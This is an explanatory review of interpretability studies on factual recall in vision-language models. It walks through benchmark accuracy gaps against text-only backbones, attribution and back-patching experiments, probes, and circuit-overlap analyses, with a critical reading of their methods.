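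The identity seems to be present in the image tokens but not to reach the question tokens early enough to help. The original hypothesis was that the model takes too long to recognize the entity, while the revised one is that it takes too long to pass the identity on. Vo and colleagues' summary, that entity recognition happens too late in the model, is closer to the original hypothesis than the data are. Text models may have a similar problem. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier work shows that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

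Which layers are left may also matter more than how many. *Too Late to Recall* offers the rival explanation that a late identity misses the early MLP layers where the backbone recalls facts. On average, the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B finish before the switch in either LLaVA-MORE model. If those routes are the last good opportunity for recall, identities that arrive at layer 17 and at layer 24 both miss it.

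### What the traced prompt leaves open

All the interventions used prompts that ask for the entity's name. For a question like "In which city is this building?", identifying the building is only an intermediate step, and the model might use the image tokens at a different layer or through different positions. The switch at layer 20 is therefore an estimate for naming the Space Needle. Applying it to the recall of "Seattle" assumes that the model identifies the building the same way in both tasks.

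Repeating the swap with a factual question, such as which city the landmark is in, would test this assumption. Replacing the Space Needle's image tokens with the Eiffel Tower's at different layers would show when the model answers "Paris" and when it answers "Seattle." If the answer changed from "Paris" to "Seattle" for swaps after about layer 20, that would mean the information needed for the city leaves the image tokens at about the same layer as the information needed for the name. It still wouldn't show whether the image tokens passed on the landmark's identity or the city itself.

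The tracing also covers only LLaVA-style models, all of which lost a large share of their accuracy. Qwen2-VL lost less, but no cross-patching result shows whether its switch also comes earlier. Min and colleagues note that such internal analyses have so far covered only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

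## Vision-language models compared with their text-only backbones

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) propose that a VLM that identifies the Space Needle late may fail to recall "Seattle" because the early MLP layers that its backbone uses to recall facts have already run. Under the remaining-depth hypothesis, the problem is instead that too few layers remain. To test their proposal, the researchers compared VLMs with their backbones, first on accuracy and then on the layers each model relies on.

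### Accuracy against the backbone

The benchmark uses pictures from Wikipedia and takes each entity's name from the title of the matching page. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked that each picture showed the entity and wrote a factual question that leaves out its name, such as "Who invented the entity shown in the image?" This produced a pool of 15,000 questions.

Venhoff and colleagues first asked each VLM to name the entity in the picture, and discarded the question if the name was wrong. They went through the pool of questions until the model had answered 1,000 valid ones. The backbone received the entity's name in its prompt instead of the picture.

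The study covers 14 VLMs: eight adapter models, one cross-attention model and five "native" models, which learned from images and text together from the start. A native model has no text-only backbone, so its comparison score presumably comes from the same model answering when given the entity's name. The table shows ten of the 14.

| Model | Design | Accuracy, named (backbone) | Accuracy, pictured (VLM) | Change in points | Relative change |
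|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | −18 | −43.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | −11 | −36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | −16 | −36.4% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | −12 | −17.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | −5 | −12.2% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | −5 | −13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | −2 | −6.7% |
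| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | +4 | +8.2% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | −4 | −5.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0% |

LLaVA-MORE's accuracy is 23%, compared with 41% for its text-only backbone, a drop of 18 percentage points, or 43.9% in relative terms. The paper reports the relative drop, which looks larger but makes it easier to compare models whose backbones differ in accuracy.

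Eleven of the 14 VLMs scored lower than their backbones, the two Gemma-3 models scored the same, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored higher. Four of the eleven lost only two to four points. With 1,000 questions, sampling error on a gap like this is around two points, so the loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B may be due to chance.

Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row, because each VLM answered questions only about entities it could name. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41% as the backbone of LLaVA-MORE but 36% as the backbone of Llama-3.2-Vision, presumably because the two VLMs recognized different entities. The paper lists Llama-2-chat models as the backbones of LLaVA-1.5, but LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, a different fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Some of the LLaVA-1.5 loss may therefore come from differences between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. The LLaVA-MORE comparison is cleaner because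 both sides use the same Llama 3.1 model.

Training on images could also have erased facts from the language model, and a comparison with the original backbone would count those as recall failures. Erasure is probably not the main cause. Cohen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with entities named and with entities pictured, and found a relative loss of 39% with pictures. If training had erased many facts, the loss relative to the backbone should be clearly larger than that, but it is 36.7%. The two tests use different questions, so this is only a rough check.

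Venhoff and colleagues asked for each name once, in a separate prompt, so a model that passed this naming test may still fail to identify the entity when it answers the question. When Min and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to name the entities in 2,264 images eight times each, it was right all eight times for only 693 images. Some of the loss in the benchmark may therefore come from inconsistent recognition.

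The test also rejects some valid cases. Pixtral-12B failed it on about 24% of the questions, and Venhoff and colleagues checked 100 of these failures by hand. Some answers were correct but worded differently, and others were too broad, such as naming the county instead of the town. They found no bias toward any subject area, so these rejections probably don't distort the comparison.

A vision-language model can match its backbone's score and still have recall failures. Vo and colleagues found them on at least 13% of the questions for both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Comparing total accuracy wouldn't reveal these failures if the picture helped on about as many other questions, for instance by showing a clue to the answer.

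### Training as a possible cause

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training. LLaVA-style models learn to use images from comparatively little data, whereas Qwen2.5-VL, also an adapter model, went through multimodal fine-tuning on more than 4 trillion tokens. Native models see images throughout their training. The early layers of Qwen2.5-VL and the native models would therefore have had the chance to adapt to image tokens.

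Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and lost 12 points, while Gemma-3-12B lost none. Depth alone doesn't explain it either, since LLaVA-1.5-13B has eight more layers than LLaVA-1.5-7B but lost almost the same share of its backbone's accuracy.

However, the evidence for an effect of training is a correlation across models that also differ in their vision encoders, backbones and release dates. The benchmark includes no pair of models that differ only in how much image data they were trained on. A direct test would train one backbone on increasing amounts of image data and measure at each stage how much its accuracy drops when a picture replaces the entity's name.

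### Attribution patching

The next experiments looked for the layers that each model depends on. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each layer from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to find how a small change in each activation would affect the output. Venhoff and colleagues applied it to three models with large losses (LLaVA-MORE and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5), two with small ones (Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B), and the text versions of all five. For each, they used 100 questions that the model had answered correctly:

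1. Run the model normally. Store the output of every MLP and attention layer, and the logits $z_{\text{clean}}$ for the next token.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that identify the entity. In the text-only model, these are the tokens of the name. In the VLM, they are the image tokens. Run the model again and store the same quantities.
3. Measure how far the noise moved the prediction, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

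$$L = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}(z_{\text{clean}}) \,\|\, \text{softmax}(z_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

4. Calculate the gradient of $L$ with respect to each stored output in the noisy run:

$$G_{\ell,b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial H^{\text{corr}}_{\ell,b}}$$

5. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the clean and noisy outputs, add up the products, and take the absolute value:

$$a_{\ell,b}(t) = \Big|\sum_d G_{\ell,b}(t,d)\,\big(H^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,b}(t,d) - H^{\text{corr}}_{\ell,b}(t,d)\big)\Big|$$

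Here $\ell$ is the layer, $b$ is its MLP or attention part, $t$ is the token and $d$ is a position within the vector. As a made-up example, suppose an output has only two dimensions, the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2), and the clean output minus the noisy one is (2, 1). The products sum to −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8, so restoring the clean output should reduce the divergence by about 0.8, and the layer's score at that token is 0.8.

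The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the noisy and clean runs, which is less accurate when the noise is strong. Venhoff and colleagues set each model's noise level so that the divergence was close to 2, which they found was enough to change the answer without destroying the output. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed noise with six times the natural spread of the embeddings, while the other models needed one or two times. The estimate also takes the absolute value, so a layer whose clean output would worsen the prediction can score as highly as one whose clean output would improve it.

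All the text-only models relied on the same two sites: the early MLP and attention layers at the name tokens, and the middle-to-late MLP and attention layers at the last token. These match enrichment and extraction in the earlier work on text. When the entity appeared in a picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same two sites, with the image tokens in place of the name tokens. The three LLaVA-style models showed only the site at the last token.

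The result fits the proposal that LLaVA-style models skip the early MLP layers. But each model was tested on 100 questions it had answered correctly, so LLaVA can sometimes produce the right fact without the early site. LLaVA-MORE still reached 23% accuracy, compared with 41% for its backbone. Some of those correct answers may be guesses, since the benchmark doesn't remove questions that a model can answer without the picture. Others may come from recall at the last token, after the tower's identity reaches it.

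It is also unclear what the early site does in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL. When the subject is named in text, Geva and colleagues showed that its vector comes to encode related words as it passes through the early MLP layers. For images, attribution patching shows only that early layers at the image tokens affect the answer. Those layers could be recalling facts about the Space Needle or just identifying it in the picture.

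### Why causal tracing found early layers in LLaVA

Basu and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for LLaVA-7B, where restoring MLP layers 1 to 4 at the words "this building" recovered the answer. The two experiments differed in which parts of the prompt were disturbed and which positions were examined.

| | Basu and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they disturbed | The words "this building", replaced with another entity's name | The image tokens, with noise |
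| What stayed intact | The picture | The question |
| Early effect in LLaVA | At the last token of the phrase | At neither the image tokens nor the question tokens |
| Measure | Rise in the answer's probability after copying in a clean output | Gradient estimate of the change in the whole prediction |

The noise experiment supports the view that restoring the phrase only points the model back to the picture. In that experiment, early layers at the question's words didn't score highly. Because the question was intact, they would have done so only if they had already taken in information from the picture that the answer depended on.

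Noise on so many image tokens may hide early effects in LLaVA, as it may have done when Basu and colleagues tried it. But the same kind of noise did reveal an early site in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the method can detect one in at least some VLMs. Repeating the word replacement on those two models would show whether it produces the same early effect in models with the site as in models without it.

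### Supplying the backbone's MLP outputs

If LLaVA fails because its early MLP layers never add the facts, then inserting the outputs of those layers from the backbone should help. For each LLaVA-style model, Venhoff and colleagues selected 100 questions that the VLM had answered wrongly and the backbone correctly. For the Space Needle, their procedure, which they call heuristic patching, would work like this:

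1. Give the backbone the question with the name, and store its MLP outputs at "Space", "Need" and "le" in a chosen range of layers.
2. Give LLaVA the photograph and the question. LLaVA's prompt doesn't contain the name, so there is no obvious place to put the outputs. Score every run of three neighboring tokens by a gradient estimate of how much inserting the outputs there would push LLaVA toward the backbone's prediction.
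3. Overwrite LLaVA's own MLP outputs at the best-scoring run, in all the chosen layers, and let it answer.

In step 2, if the two models predict different next tokens, the score is the change in the difference between the two tokens' logits. If they predict the same token, the score is based on how closely LLaVA's probabilities match the backbone's over the backbone's ten most likely tokens.

On average, this corrected 35% of the wrong answers. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%. Back-patching LLaVA's own image tokens corrected 13%.

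The result shows that LLaVA's later layers can still use what the backbone's early MLP layers produce. LLaVA therefore kept the ability to extract a fact after training on images, at least for some questions. The result is weaker evidence that LLaVA's own early layers would supply the fact if the identity arrived sooner. The inserted outputs come from a run in which the backbone had read the name, so they may already contain the answer, "Seattle".

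The choice of position also favors the method. The search looks for the position where the patch moves LLaVA toward the backbone's prediction, which is always correct for these 100 questions. The random baseline has no such guidance, so some of the 19-point difference may come from the search rather than the content of the outputs. A fairer control would run the same search with the outputs for a different entity. If CN Tower outputs moved LLaVA's answer to "Toronto", that would show that the patch carries facts about a particular building.

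Venhoff and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best one for each model. Accuracy fell as they widened the range, which they take as a sign that the early layers matter most. Choosing the best range after seeing the results will have raised the 35% figure somewhat.

The test included only questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, so it didn't measure whether patching would make correct answers wrong. The 35% figure is therefore not the share of the accuracy gap that the patch closes. If patching left all the correct answers unchanged, and the net gap shrank in proportion, LLaVA-MORE would regain about 6 of its 18 lost points.

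About two thirds of the wrong answers remained wrong after the patch. Venhoff and colleagues did not expect a full recovery, because LLaVA's language model is no longer identical to the original backbone and there is no natural position for the patch. They also inserted only MLP outputs, although the early site in the backbones included attention layers. Copying one block of layers might also fall short because, as Hochman and colleagues found, text-only models spread a fact over several layers, often with gaps.

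Back-patching tests lateness more directly in one way, because it gives LLaVA's early layers a more developed version of its own image tokens and adds nothing from the backbone. It did no better than random placement, which is some evidence against the idea that timing alone is the problem. But the test was limited. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the copied vectors went into layers 13 to 23, which are not early layers. In the two smaller models, they came from layers 6 to 16, which may be too early for the image tokens to encode the entity's identity well.

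### When the entity becomes readable

Venhoff and colleagues trained linear probes on five VLMs to find out when each one forms a representation of the entity. They took 2,500 images from 50 classes of ImageNet, a dataset of labeled photographs, and had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about each image. At every layer, they averaged the vectors at the question's tokens and trained a probe to predict the class from that average. They trained the probes on 20% of the images, about ten per class, and tested them on the rest.

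In the three LLaVA-style models, the probes performed poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes were accurate at every layer. This is the paper's main evidence that LLaVA-style models resolve the entity late, but it has two important limits.

The probes predict ImageNet classes, which are categories, and telling 50 categories apart is much easier than identifying one building among all those the model can recognize. High probe accuracy in the first layers of Gemma-3 therefore doesn't establish that the model has identified the Space Needle there. Those layers might only have encoded that the picture shows a tower.

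The second is that the probes read the question's tokens, not the image tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found that in open recognition questions, the object's identity generally doesn't pass through the question's words. The result also held for Qwen3-VL-4B when the researchers patched three neighboring layers together, so it wasn't an artifact of testing one layer at a time. A probe at the question's words may therefore miss an identity that is already present in the image tokens. This probably applies to the entities that LLaVA-MORE could still name when Cohen and colleagues froze its image tokens from layer 0.

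GPT-4.1 also knew each image's class when it wrote the question, so the wording may hint at the answer. For example, a question about a wingspan suggests a bird. All five models presumably received the same questions, so such hints don't explain the differences between models, but they may have raised the early scores in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

### Image tokens at the input

Venhoff and colleagues trace the delay to a mismatch at the model's input between the adapter's output and the backbone's word embeddings. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through three LLaVA-style models and found that the average cosine similarity between the two, ignoring its sign, was 0.06 to 0.08. On this scale, 0 means that two vectors are at right angles and 1 means that they point in the same or opposite directions.

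However, an image token could still resemble the few words that matter even if the average similarity is low. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, listed the five word embeddings closest to each image token. The correct object label was often among them in the shallow and middle layers of four models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They also found that about 40% of the image tokens carry no information specific to the picture, which would pull the average down.

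The image tokens resemble later-layer text even more closely. *LatentLens* (2026) compared them with the vectors of words in context at every layer of the language model. Most of the closest matches for the image tokens at the input came from layer 8 in a model that combines OLMo-7B with SigLIP, and from layer 16 with Qwen2-7B as the backbone. Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the lengths of the vectors, and report that image tokens can enter the model at a middle layer without harm. For most standard tasks, skipping the attention and MLP steps that process the image tokens had a negligible effect on performance.

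This suggests another explanation for the skipped early layers. The vision encoder has already interpreted much of the picture, so image tokens enter the backbone resembling text that has passed through several layers. They contain what the model needs to describe a scene or read a sign, but may lack what it needs to answer a factual question. When the backbone reads "Space Needle", its early layers interpret the name and also add "Seattle". A vision encoder can supply the interpretation but is less likely to encode the city. If so, the early layers would fail to add the fact because the image tokens don't resemble a name, even when they identify the tower from the start. No experiment has yet distinguished this possibility from the model identifying the tower only in later layers.

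Studies also disagree about how much image tokens change inside the language model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that in models that place image tokens in the text sequence, these tokens gradually converge with the text representations across layers. In two designs that feed the image into the model layer by layer, the image and text representations stay separate throughout.

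Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process then Retrieve* that the image tokens barely change until late in the model. They cite *Too Late to Recall* and try to explain why VLMs use visual information late, but they did not test factual recall. They mainly asked PaliGemma-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B "How many objects are in the image?" about 100 to 200 pictures.

In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, the image tokens changed little from one layer to the next through layer 10 and more after that. Shanbhag and colleagues copied vectors from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17. This hardly affected the output when done at the image tokens (KL divergence 0.20) but severely disrupted it when done at the text tokens (34.23). The other two models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a VLM first processes the text and then retrieves the visual information, which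 was available from the beginning.

The patching doesn't establish this. By layer 15 of 18, the answer position may already have received all the information it uses from the image tokens, in which case overwriting those tokens would have no effect however much they had changed. Swapping the image tokens in late layers also had little effect in Cohen and colleagues' LLaVA-style models. Overwriting the text tokens, however, overwrites the answer position too, which erases the prediction itself.

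In another test, Shanbhag and colleagues replaced eight image tokens at the input with their nearest word embeddings, and the model paid more attention to those positions. They think this happens because words carry less meaning than image tokens when they enter the model and so need more processing. Another possible explanation is that the backbone's attention layers may favor word embeddings because they were trained on words.

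Switching off the five or ten attention heads that attend most to the image raised accuracy on questions from 68% to 72%, but with twenty switched off, accuracy returned to 68%. The model may have made little use of the picture, or it may have relied on other heads. The study gives no direct support for the skipped-layer explanation of factual recall, and it lists its small samples as a limitation.

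*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), the closest parallel in another medium, applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a language model that handles both text and speech. With text, the strongest effects were around the subject's tokens, much as in text-only models. Spoken questions activated this mechanism much less readily. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the noise in their experiment or the way the model maps speech to text. Experiments that add noise to image tokens leave the same uncertainty.

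### Writing the name before answering

A VLM might get around the skipped layers by writing down the tower's name, which it can then process as text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers. The VLMs had to briefly describe the image, identify the entity, summarize what they knew about it, and then answer. The backbones received a similar prompt without the steps about the image.

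| Model | Backbone, without → with reasoning | VLM, without → with reasoning | Gap in points, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% → 46% | 23% → 28% | 18 → 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% → 35% | 19% → 18% | 11 → 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% → 45% | 28% → 37% | 16 → 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% → 72% | 56% → 71% | 12 → 1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% → 45% | 36% → 48% | 5 → −3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% → 35% | 28% → 43% | 2 → −8 |
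| Gemma-3-12B | 40% → 41% | 40% → 46% | 0 → −5 |
| GPT-4o | 77% → 79% | 73% → 79% | 4 → 0 |

A negative gap means that the VLM did better than its backbone. Thirteen of the 14 VLMs improved, most of them by more than their backbones did. The Pixtral models recovered nearly all of their loss, or more than all of it. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a promising remedy for models that can't be trained further on images.

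Chain-of-thought prompting worked least well for the models it should help most. LLaVA-MORE and its backbone both gained five points, so the gap between them stayed at 18. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse while its backbone improved. Venhoff and colleagues say that the prompting often makes LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses less structured, which could cause errors unrelated to recall. The gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B halved, but the model still trailed its backbone by eight points.

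If the skipped layers explained the whole loss, writing the correct name should bring a VLM close to its backbone. The LLaVA results don't show this, but they don't refute the explanation either because, as Min and colleagues note, the prompt's effect was measured only by the accuracy of the final answer. A model might have written the wrong name in its reasoning, or no name at all. Sorting the responses by whether the right name appears before the answer would identify these cases.

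It is also unclear why Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat its backbone by eight points. Its long training on images and text may have taught it facts that the backbone lacks, or the pictures may contain clues that help once the model describes them. Either would raise a VLM's score without repairing recall, so matching its backbone's score does not prove that a VLM now uses the backbone's recall mechanism.

*TokenSwap* (2026), a more recent benchmark, replaced words in text questions with matching images. Every model tested became less accurate, by 13.5 points with one image and by around 20 with more. Models trained to reason lost less accuracy than others, but the prompting strategies tested didn't reduce the loss. The benchmark measures how much accuracy models lose in general when pictures replace words, not how well they recall facts in particular, but it suggests that a model may need to learn to reason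 about images during training, and that asking for reasoning in the prompt is not always enough.

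## The components used for pictured and for named entities

*Too Late to Recall* measured the importance of whole layers. But one layer holds dozens of attention heads or thousands of MLP neurons, so two prompts can depend on the same layer but use different parts of it. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the individual heads and neurons that three VLMs use when a question's subject is pictured and when it is named.

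### Athletes, musicians and landmarks

The factual-recall task asks which sport an athlete plays, which instrument a musician plays or which country a landmark is in. The text version names the subject first, as in "Consider Dennis Rodman. What sport does this athlete play? Answer in a single word." In the image version, a photograph replaces the first sentence. The photographs come from Wikimedia Commons and exclude any that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a basketball.

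The study has four other tasks, each with an image version and a text version: counting objects, working out a sum, naming the color of an object from its place in a row, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. None of these requires a stored fact about an entity, so they help show which findings are specific to recall.

| Model | Factual recall, named | Factual recall, pictured | Gap in points |
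|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 5.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 38.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 14.2 |

These gaps include more than recall failures. The paper describes no check that the model recognized the person or landmark. The image and text versions also cover different entities. The method needs every prompt in a task to line up token by token, so the team kept only names for which "Consider" plus the name was exactly five tokens long. This left 416 to 454 text questions per model, compared with 1,265 image questions. *Too Late to Recall*, which tested only entities the model could name, found much smaller gaps for Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

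### How the study finds a circuit

A circuit is a minimal set of connected components that performs a task. Here a component is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one token position, so the same head at "Rodman" and at "sport" counts as two components. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. One row of the layer's first weight matrix determines which inputs activate it, and one column of the last matrix determines what it adds to the vector.

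Nikankin and colleagues scored the components with a refined form of attribution patching. They paired each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has the same form but a different answer. For example, a prompt about Dennis Rodman could be paired with one about a tennis player. They measured how much each component's activation differs between the two prompts and estimated how strongly that activation affects the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "tennis".

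The refinement, called integrated gradients, relies less on the assumption that the output changes linearly. It blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, from mostly the tennis player's to entirely Rodman's, and averages the gradients. A component's score is the absolute value of the product of the average gradient and the difference in the component's activation between the two prompts. The team averaged these scores over many prompts.

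The question is worded the same in both prompts, so a component that only identifies that the question asks for a sport has the same activation in both and scores zero. The circuits therefore show how information about the entity reaches the answer, but not how the model processes the relation, which is the other part of the account of text recall.

The next step is to keep a certain percentage of the highest-scoring components and test whether they are enough. The researchers ran the original prompt but overwrote every component outside the circuit with its activation from the counterfactual. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives, averaged over prompts:

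$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

LD is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual one, measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the full model. Suppose the right answer is "basketball" and the counterfactual is "tennis", and LD is 6 for the full model and −4 when the experimenter overwrites everything. If LD is 4 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (4 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 80%.

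Nikankin and colleagues selected the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. For factual recall, the text circuits contain 2% of all components in Qwen2-VL and 5% in the other two models. The image circuits are four times as large, with 8% of components in Qwen2-VL and 20% in the other two. The team expected larger image circuits because a picture takes up many more token positions than a name.

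The circuit sizes may be less precise than the criterion suggests. Of the study's 30 circuits, eight contain exactly 20% of the components and none contains between 10% and 20%. The image circuits for factual recall reached 94.6% faithfulness in Pixtral and 92.8% in Gemma, so smaller circuits might also have met the criterion.

### How far the circuits overlap

The team divided each circuit into three parts: the components at the image tokens or the name, those at the words of the question, and those at the answer position. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, then rescaled it so that 0% is the overlap expected between two random circuits of the same sizes and 100% is a perfect match.

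Averaged over the three models and five tasks, the overlap was about 18% for whole circuits. It differed greatly by position:

| Position | Overlap | Effect of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens or name | Close to 0% | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Words of the question | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer position | 38% | Little loss |

No patch of a photograph corresponds to the token "Rodman", so for the first row the team ignored exact positions and compared only which heads and neurons appeared. Even so, the overlap was no better than chance. The overlap at the answer position varied by task.

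The difference in circuit size explains some of the low overlap. If an image circuit has four times as many components as a text circuit, the overlap can't exceed 25%, even if the image circuit contains the whole text circuit. The rescaling doesn't correct for this limit, because it is calculated as if 100% were attainable. The 12% overlap at the question's words may be closer to the maximum than it looks, depending on how the extra components divide among the three parts.

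Circuits can also have different structures but do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small text models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked specialized, but the parts specific to one condition also worked in the others. Even repeating the extraction under the same condition produced different circuits. The researchers conclude that structural differences alone don't show that circuits use different mechanisms, and they recommend testing whether the circuits can replace each other.

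That affects how to interpret the 12% and the 38%, because Nikankin and colleagues' scale runs from random circuits to a perfect match. It doesn't account for how much two circuits extracted from the same version of a task would overlap. If repeated extraction from text prompts alone gave an overlap of 50%, for example, 38% between images and text would be a small difference.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compares a text model trained for mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Math, with its vision counterpart, Qwen2.5-7B-VL. Of the neurons active in either model on inference tasks, 74.5% were active in both. This suggests that much of the backbone's machinery survives training on images. But the overlap is between two related models, so it is not evidence that a photograph and a name activate the same neurons within one VLM.

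### Exchanging parts of the circuits

The exchange test provides the kind of evidence that Bayat Makou and colleagues ask for. To exchange the question part, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a photograph, keeping the image circuit's components intact at the image tokens and the answer position, and the text circuit's components intact at the question's words. They gave all other components counterfactual activations, as before. They did the reverse for named entities and averaged the two faithfulness scores. The exchange changed only which components stayed intact, and no vectors moved between the image run and the text run.

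The scores were scaled between the faithfulness with a random part of the same size (the lower bound) and the faithfulness of the original circuit (the upper bound). Swapping the question part or the answer part of the circuit had little effect in any task, but swapping the part at the image tokens or the name did as badly as using random components.

The model therefore seems to have several sets of components that can do the same work at the question and answer positions. Hochman and colleagues found similar redundancy across layers for named entities.

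The successful exchanges deserve some caution because keeping a component intact also keeps all its outgoing connections, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this kind of test can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected connections. Their figure comes from circuits built out of connections, and Nikankin and colleagues did not claim to identify individual connections, but the leniency applies to both. The failed exchange at the image tokens is more convincing, because a difference appeared there even under a lenient test.

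### Enrichment and extraction

The results at the answer position favor a shared extraction stage. The components that retrieve "basketball" when the prompt names Rodman can largely replace those that retrieve it when the prompt shows him in an image. *Too Late to Recall* also found a late site at the last token in every model, which fits a shared stage.

Two tasks can share a function without sharing their most important attention heads. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) studies how Qwen3-VL-8B finds the right image in a long prompt. The top head for finding images ranked 118th of 1,152 for finding a number in text, the top head for text ranked 137th for images, and no head was in the top ten for both. The most important image heads were in layers 19 to 23, and the most important text heads were in layers 23 to 32. However, the tasks differed in more than the type of input, and the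 text ranking is based on attention weights without an intervention. Both tasks also require retrieving information from the prompt, not from the model's weights.

For enrichment, by contrast, the heads and neurons that matter at the name "Rodman" aren't the ones that matter at his photograph. The model may recall Rodman's sport through different neurons when it is given a picture. Alternatively, the components at the image tokens may mainly recognize him, which a name doesn't require, and the model may recall the sport somewhere else.

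The exchange test can't separate these explanations. Replacing the image components with those for names removes whatever recognizes Rodman, so the model would fail even if both versions used the same neurons to recall the fact. The same failure occurred in all five tasks, including sums, so it isn't specific to stored facts.

A more direct test would switch off the neurons that add "basketball" at the name and leave the image circuit alone. If the model still answered correctly from the photograph, it would be getting the fact from other neurons. If it failed but could still name Rodman, the pictured and named versions would share at least part of the recall step.

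### Moving later image vectors into earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues next compared the image tokens with the tokens of the matching text prompt. At each layer, they found the most similar text vector for every image token and averaged the similarities. The average rose with depth, but mostly after information from the image had already passed to the question's tokens. In Gemma-3-12B, however, similarity was high through most layers.

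This led them to try back-patching, the technique that Biran and colleagues introduced for two-hop questions in text. The best setting for factual recall in Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, moved a block of five layers centered on layer 11 to a block centered on layer 6. For the photograph of Rodman, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the photograph and the question, and store the vectors at all image tokens after layers 9 to 13.
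2. Run the same prompt again. After layer 4, replace the vectors at the image tokens with those stored from layer 9. After layer 5, use those from layer 10, and continue until the vectors from layer 13 replace those after layer 8.
3. Let the model finish normally from layer 9.

In the second run, the question's tokens attend to image vectors that have gone through five more layers than usual. The image tokens then pass through layers 9 to 13 a second time. The procedure uses nothing from the text version of the prompt or from another model.

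The team tried blocks of one, three and five layers at many source and destination layers, and reported the best setting for each model and task. Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between image and text prompts. About a quarter of the total gain came from Pixtral's 17.8-point rise on the happy-or-sad task. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard benchmark of questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

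Factual recall improved much less. In the table, the share of the gap closed is the gain divided by the gap in accuracy between named and pictured entities.

| Model | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed | Centers of the best blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.3 | 6% | Layer 11 to layer 6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 2.4 | 6% | Layer 32 to layer 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.8 | 13% | Layer 34 to layer 20 |

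Even these gains may be overestimates, because the paper doesn't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the layers, and the best of several hundred settings will usually score slightly higher than no patch by luck alone. If the evaluation used all 1,265 image questions, Qwen2-VL's gain is about four more correct answers.

As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts in the same way. Those vectors already represent text, so any gain would have to come from the extra computation. Image prompts gained more than text prompts in about 79% of cases across the study. But for factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3-12B, text prompts gained more in over half of the layer settings, so the small improvements there may have little to do with making image vectors more like text. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that identifying an entity may instead need more processing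 at the question's words.

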